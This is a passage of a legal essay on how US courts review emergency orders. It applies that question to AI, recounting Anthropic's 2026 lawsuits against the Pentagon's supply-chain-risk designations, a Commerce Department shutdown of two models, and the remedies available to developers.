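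Judges look harder at an official's response to an emergency than at the decision to declare one. In 1931 Governor Ross Sterling of Texas declared an insurrection in the East Texas oil fields, sent in the National Guard and limited how much oil each well could pump. In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), the Supreme Court gave him wide discretion to decide that he needed troops, but held that courts decide whether a particular measure goes too far. The limits on oil production were unlawful because they did nothing to put down violence. A developer whose training run had nothing to do with the declared danger could make the same argument.

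In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the Supreme Court again separated the meaning of the statute from the facts of the emergency. President Trump had called National Guard troops into service around Chicago under a law that applies when the president cannot enforce federal law "with the regular forces". The two sides disagreed sharply about how violent the local protests were. The justices refused to let the deployment go ahead, mainly because they read "regular forces" to mean the military rather than civilian officers, so the dispute over the violence hardly mattered. The ruling was only interim, but a company could challenge an AI order in the same way, by disputing the meaning of "export", "threat of war" or "any interest".

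Some statutes grant a power only if a certain fact is true, such as that a threat comes largely from abroad. Judges then have to look at the evidence, but not closely. In a 2025 case about troops in Los Angeles, a federal appeals court asked only whether the president's view fell within a "range of honest judgment", a phrase from the Texas oil case. The government would usually pass that test in an AI emergency. Its evidence might be classified test results for a model, which a judge can read without showing them to the company's lawyers but would struggle to evaluate.

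This kind of deference has gone badly wrong before. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that military necessity justified expelling Japanese Americans from the West Coast. In 1983 a federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction because government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports that contradicted the army.

A company can also argue that officials gave a false reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's plan to ask about citizenship on the census because the department's explanation did not match how it had decided. A company needs unusually strong evidence to win with this argument. Anthropic had such evidence against the Pentagon in 2026, and it won in one court and lost in another.

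### The Pentagon's two designations

On February 26, 2026, Anthropic publicly refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. The next afternoon, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

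Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, comes from a 2010 law and lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress sent challenges under the 2018 act straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and did so on March 9. It asked Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco to strike down the two posts and the designation under section 3252, and it asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the designation under section 4713.

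### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating Anthropic's contract. Michael dated it March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted sworn statements that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before use. The government offered no evidence against this. It argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws, and conceded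 that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

The government's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic. Michael had written that the risk grew when the company began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin took this as direct evidence that officials were punishing the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Other evidence suggested that nobody at the Pentagon feared sabotage. Before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic's services. The day after the designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Agencies later began working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

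Lin also found that the designation did not fit the statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She read those words as describing covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The Pentagon had also skipped steps. It had to explain to Congress which milder measures it had considered, but its letters discussed none. Its own rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it used Michael's instead.

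Lin's due process ruling depended on urgency. Officials may act before hearing from the company if they can't wait, but here they controlled when any future version of Claude went into use. Anthropic saw the reasons for its designation only after it sued, and she thought the company could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about the technology if he had asked.

Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, made the best case against Lin's ruling. He wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That concern is reasonable, but the Pentagon could have met it by buying from someone else, since Lin left it free to end its contracts with Anthropic.

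### Why the steel seizure argument failed

Anthropic lost one important claim before Lin, who addressed it in barely a page. Citing the steel seizure case, the company argued that no statute and no part of the Constitution let Trump order every agency to stop using its products.

Anthropic had mentioned four federal contracting statutes, but only as examples, and had not claimed that Trump violated any of them. Under *Dalton v. Specter*, a statutory violation alone would not have supported a constitutional claim anyway. Anthropic therefore had to show that Trump had clearly exceeded whatever constitutional authority he had of his own, and Lin found that a few passing references did not show this.

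Its other claims did not depend on the source of Trump's power. Officials may not punish a company for its speech even when they have every power they claim, and an agency head must follow the statute he cites. Lin could therefore stop the agencies from carrying out Trump's order without deciding whether Trump had the authority to give it.

A developer ordered to shut down a model would have a stronger version of the claim that failed. Trump was telling his own agencies what to use, which a president has some natural authority to do. Ordering a developer to switch off its own servers is much closer to Truman's takeover of private mills.

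### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation, 2–1, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that in May both judges had signaled doubts about Anthropic's challenge, and that Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box".

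The 2018 act defines supply-chain risk more broadly than the 2010 law. It applies to "any person" rather than an "adversary", and its list of dangers ends with "otherwise manipulate" rather than "otherwise subvert". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive required. Anthropic controls what Claude will do, partly to stop some uses, so it fit the definition even if its intentions were good.

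Katsas relied on much the same memorandum as Lin but drew different conclusions. Anthropic told the court that it could not switch Claude off remotely. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas answered that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the military cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a secret operation abroad. Lin had discounted that episode because Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

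The majority found no retaliation. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. It also rejected Anthropic's complaint about notice. The majority thought an earlier hearing would have changed nothing, because the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its reasons on March 19, considered the company's reply and reaffirmed the designation on June 3.

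Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the meaning of the statute. The words around "manipulate" include "sabotage" and "maliciously", and she concluded that the list describes "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, a contractor that openly enforces limits the Pentagon dislikes does not fit that description. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that she thought Anthropic did meet the definition, but the passages of her dissent that CCIA and Bot Mutiny quote show that this is wrong.

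Henderson has the better reading. If "manipulate" has no element of deceit, nearly every software company manipulates its product, because it decides what the product will do and restricts how customers may use it. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier similarly argues that the majority took key meanings from a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 even though an earlier law said "adversary".

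### Where the two courts really disagreed

The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older, narrower statute. Whether an order survives can therefore depend on a word or two in the statute, even when the company, the facts and the national security claim are the same.

The two rulings do conflict over speech. Lin found that officials acted because Anthropic criticized them in public, while the D.C. Circuit found that they acted because the company refused a contract term. Part of the difference is that Lin was also judging the two angry posts of February 27, in which Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". But she reached the same conclusion about the formal designation, whose supporting memorandum complained repeatedly about the press. The government would probably have done better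 in her court if Trump and Hegseth had posted nothing.

They also conflict over urgency. Five weeks before it ruled against Anthropic, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have let Hesai, a Chinese company, respond before labeling it a "Chinese military company". Lin relied on that decision and saw no reason to give an American company less opportunity to respond. She also refused to assume that an early reply would have made no difference.

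In an AI emergency, how courts treat the technology may matter more than either point. Lin reasoned that every AI model is opaque, so Claude's opacity was no reason to single out Anthropic. Katsas and Rao treated the unpredictability of AI as a reason to defer to the Pentagon. If judges accept that nobody can be sure what a model will do, officials can show some risk from almost any model, and a statute that requires only a risk will restrain them very little.

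### Appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled on the request by mid-November. The company argues that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Full courts rarely agree to rehear a panel's decision, but Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit probably will, since it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

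On April 2, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. It did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The appeal matters less now because Lin's final judgment in August replaced the provisional injunction. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that both rulings could face years of appeals.

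### Buying a model and switching one off

Both cases concern government purchasing, where judges give officials more freedom than almost anywhere else. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier. Neither court had to consider an order that stopped a company from serving private customers.

One part of the dispute did come close to that. Hegseth's post would have made thousands of private companies choose between the military and Anthropic, even for work that had nothing to do with defense. Lin treated the government as acting as a ruler rather than a customer here, so she did not give it the extra latitude it gets when managing its own contracts. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban and did not try to defend it.

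A shutdown order would be the same kind of act, so the D.C. Circuit's decision should help the government less than its tone suggests. But time pressure would help the government. The Pentagon had months to replace Claude, whereas a judge asked to restore a model that had just attacked a hospital would have very little time to decide whether officials were right.

### How a judge suspends an order

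A company that can't wait for a final ruling can ask for a temporary restraining order, which a federal judge may grant within hours. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for about as long. The company can then seek a preliminary injunction, which follows a hearing and can last until the case ends. If the government loses at either stage, it can ask a higher court for a stay, which puts the judge's order on hold during the appeal. A company that goes directly to an appeals court, as Anthropic did under the 2018 act, asks that court to stay the government's action.

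The tests for all of these are similar. Judges ask whether the company will probably win in the end, whether it will suffer harm that money can't repair, and which result would do less damage to the other side and the public. A company with the better legal argument can therefore still lose.

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited whom an early injunction can protect. Several judges had blocked nationwide President Trump's order ending automatic citizenship for some children born in the United States. The justices ruled 6–3 that judges probably lack the power to block a policy for everyone. A judge may give complete relief to the people who sued but generally to no one else. The Court left open class actions, in which a few people sue for a large group, and a judge's power under the APA to cancel an agency's action.

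The limit would hardly matter to a developer that challenged an order against its own model, because complete relief would mean turning the model back on, which would also benefit its customers. But if the president ordered every laboratory to stop training, a laboratory that didn't sue would probably have to keep obeying even after a competitor won. A customer would have the most trouble winning broad relief. Legion LegalTech, the California company that sued over the June 2026 shutdown, might have won access only for its own Canadian programmers. Challengers to export controls also can't use the APA to get around *CASA*, because Congress exempted those controls from APA review.

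### Weighing the harms

Two days after it sued, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the second designation, and the court refused on April 8. The court called the legal questions novel and difficult. It also acknowledged that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). It decided the request by weighing the limited financial risk to one company if the designation stayed in force against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains vital AI technology "during an active military conflict", according to MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026).

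All three judges joined that order, including Henderson. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the argument six weeks later. In September she voted to strike it down. Even she was unwilling to overrule the Pentagon at the start, though the court did speed up the case.

A developer would probably get the same answer if its model were attacking hospitals or power stations. It would be asking a judge to risk lives to protect its revenue, based on papers its lawyers had written overnight. In 1952, however, Judge David Pine accepted that a steel strike might do terrible damage, but thought a court ruling that accepted "unlimited and unrestrained Executive power" would do more. Few judges would write that during an attack, though more might if officials were only predicting one.

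How closely and how fast judges examined an order would depend a great deal on whether it could be undone. If the government halted a training run, the developer could save the partly trained weights and resume a few weeks later, so a judge might let the halt stand on the view that the company would lose mostly time and money. Deleting the only copy of a model would be permanent. An order to hand over the weights would be nearly as bad for the company, because a court could later order the agency to destroy its copy, but the agency's staff would still know what they had learned from it. Companies should therefore find it much easier to get early relief against an order to delete or hand over a model than against a halt.

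### Four disputes compared

The table counts days from the start of each measure. The two Anthropic designations have separate rows because one court suspended the designation before it and the other did not.

| Government action | First court response | Final ruling or latest stage | What happened in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, April 8, 1952 | April 29 (day 21): Judge Pine ruled against it, and an appeals court put his order on hold the next day | June 2, 1952 (day 55): Supreme Court struck it down | The mills ran for most of the period |
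| IEEPA tariffs, from February 4, 2025 | May 28, 2025 (day 113): trial court ruled against them, and an appeals court put the ruling on hold the next day | February 20, 2026 (day 381): Supreme Court struck them down | The government collected over $200 billion from its new tariffs in 2025, most of it under IEEPA |
| Shutdown of two Anthropic models, June 12, 2026 | None | June 30, 2026 (day 18): Commerce lifted the order, and no court ruled | Anthropic built a new filter and accepted conditions on future releases |
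| Trump and Hegseth's posts, February 27, 2026, and the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | March 26 (day 27): Judge Lin blocked them | August 27, 2026 (day 181): Lin struck them down | Agencies dropped Claude within days, and Lin's injunction then restored the earlier position |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, March 3, 2026 | April 8 (day 36): D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it | September 25, 2026 (day 206): D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing | The designation stayed in force throughout |

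The Supreme Court decided the steel case about as fast as it can. It took the case before the appeals court had ruled, heard argument nine days later and published seven opinions within three more weeks. A developer whose case moved at the same speed would still be without its model for nearly two months, from the seizure to the ruling.

In both cases that the government eventually lost in the Supreme Court, an appeals court let the measure continue after the government's first loss. Truman's seizure of the steel mills gave him almost eight more weeks of steel production during the Korean War. Workers struck for 53 days after the ruling, so the seizure delayed the stoppage he feared but didn't prevent it. The tariffs raised revenue for a year and gave the president bargaining power, and foreign governments made trade deals because of them before the Court ruled.

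The June shutdown is the clearest example of how an order can achieve its purpose without surviving in court. Lutnick got the fix he wanted, along with promises about later models, within 18 days, and the government has faced no consequences even if the order was unlawful. Judge Lin needed 27 days to issue a preliminary injunction in a case where the evidence strongly favored the company and Anthropic had sued within ten days of the first announcement.

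Officials can also use a stay, which puts a judge's order on hold, to take actions that no later ruling will reverse. Lawfare reported that in May 2025 the Trump administration fired 600 contractors at Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, while an appeals court had a judge's injunction on hold. An agency with a temporary right to a model's weights could similarly do a lot with them before a court ended that right.

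### Do injunctions and damages restrain officials?

Defenders of the present system can answer that officials are careful because they know a judge may stop them early, and there is evidence for this. Judges blocked the 2020 restrictions on WeChat and TikTok before they took full effect. Lin's injunction protected Anthropic for five months, and the Pentagon never defended its broadest measure.

But officials had announced the 2020 bans weeks ahead, which gave the users time to sue, while Lutnick gave Anthropic about 90 minutes. A judge could in theory have issued a restraining order that Friday night, but only by overruling a cabinet secretary on classified intelligence she had not seen, under a statute that bars most ordinary review. The threat of an early injunction deters slow, public orders much better than sudden ones, and officials have reason to act suddenly in an emergency.

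The risk of paying damages restrains them even less. The APA lets a judge cancel an agency's action but not compensate a company for its losses. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some lawsuits against the government, but not over decisions that involve a policy judgment. The president is immune from damages for his official acts, and other officials usually are too unless they violated a right that courts had already clearly established. The duty to pay for a taking may not help either, because courts have doubted that it applies to a seizure that no official had legal authority to order. Importers could ask for their tariff money back because the government was holding it, but a developer's lost sales would have gone to its competitors, so the government would have no money to refund.

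Companies could address this by refusing to drop a case when the government withdraws an order. Courts normally dismiss a lawsuit once there is nothing left to stop, but they make an exception when an order ends too soon for a full court case and the same company may well face another. The Supreme Court has treated two years as short enough. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the June controls, so if Anthropic had sued, it would have had a good argument for continuing the case after July 1. A ruling that access to a model is not an export would have come far too late for Fable, but Commerce would have had to address it before sending the next letter. Anthropic negotiated instead, and a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release will often do the same.
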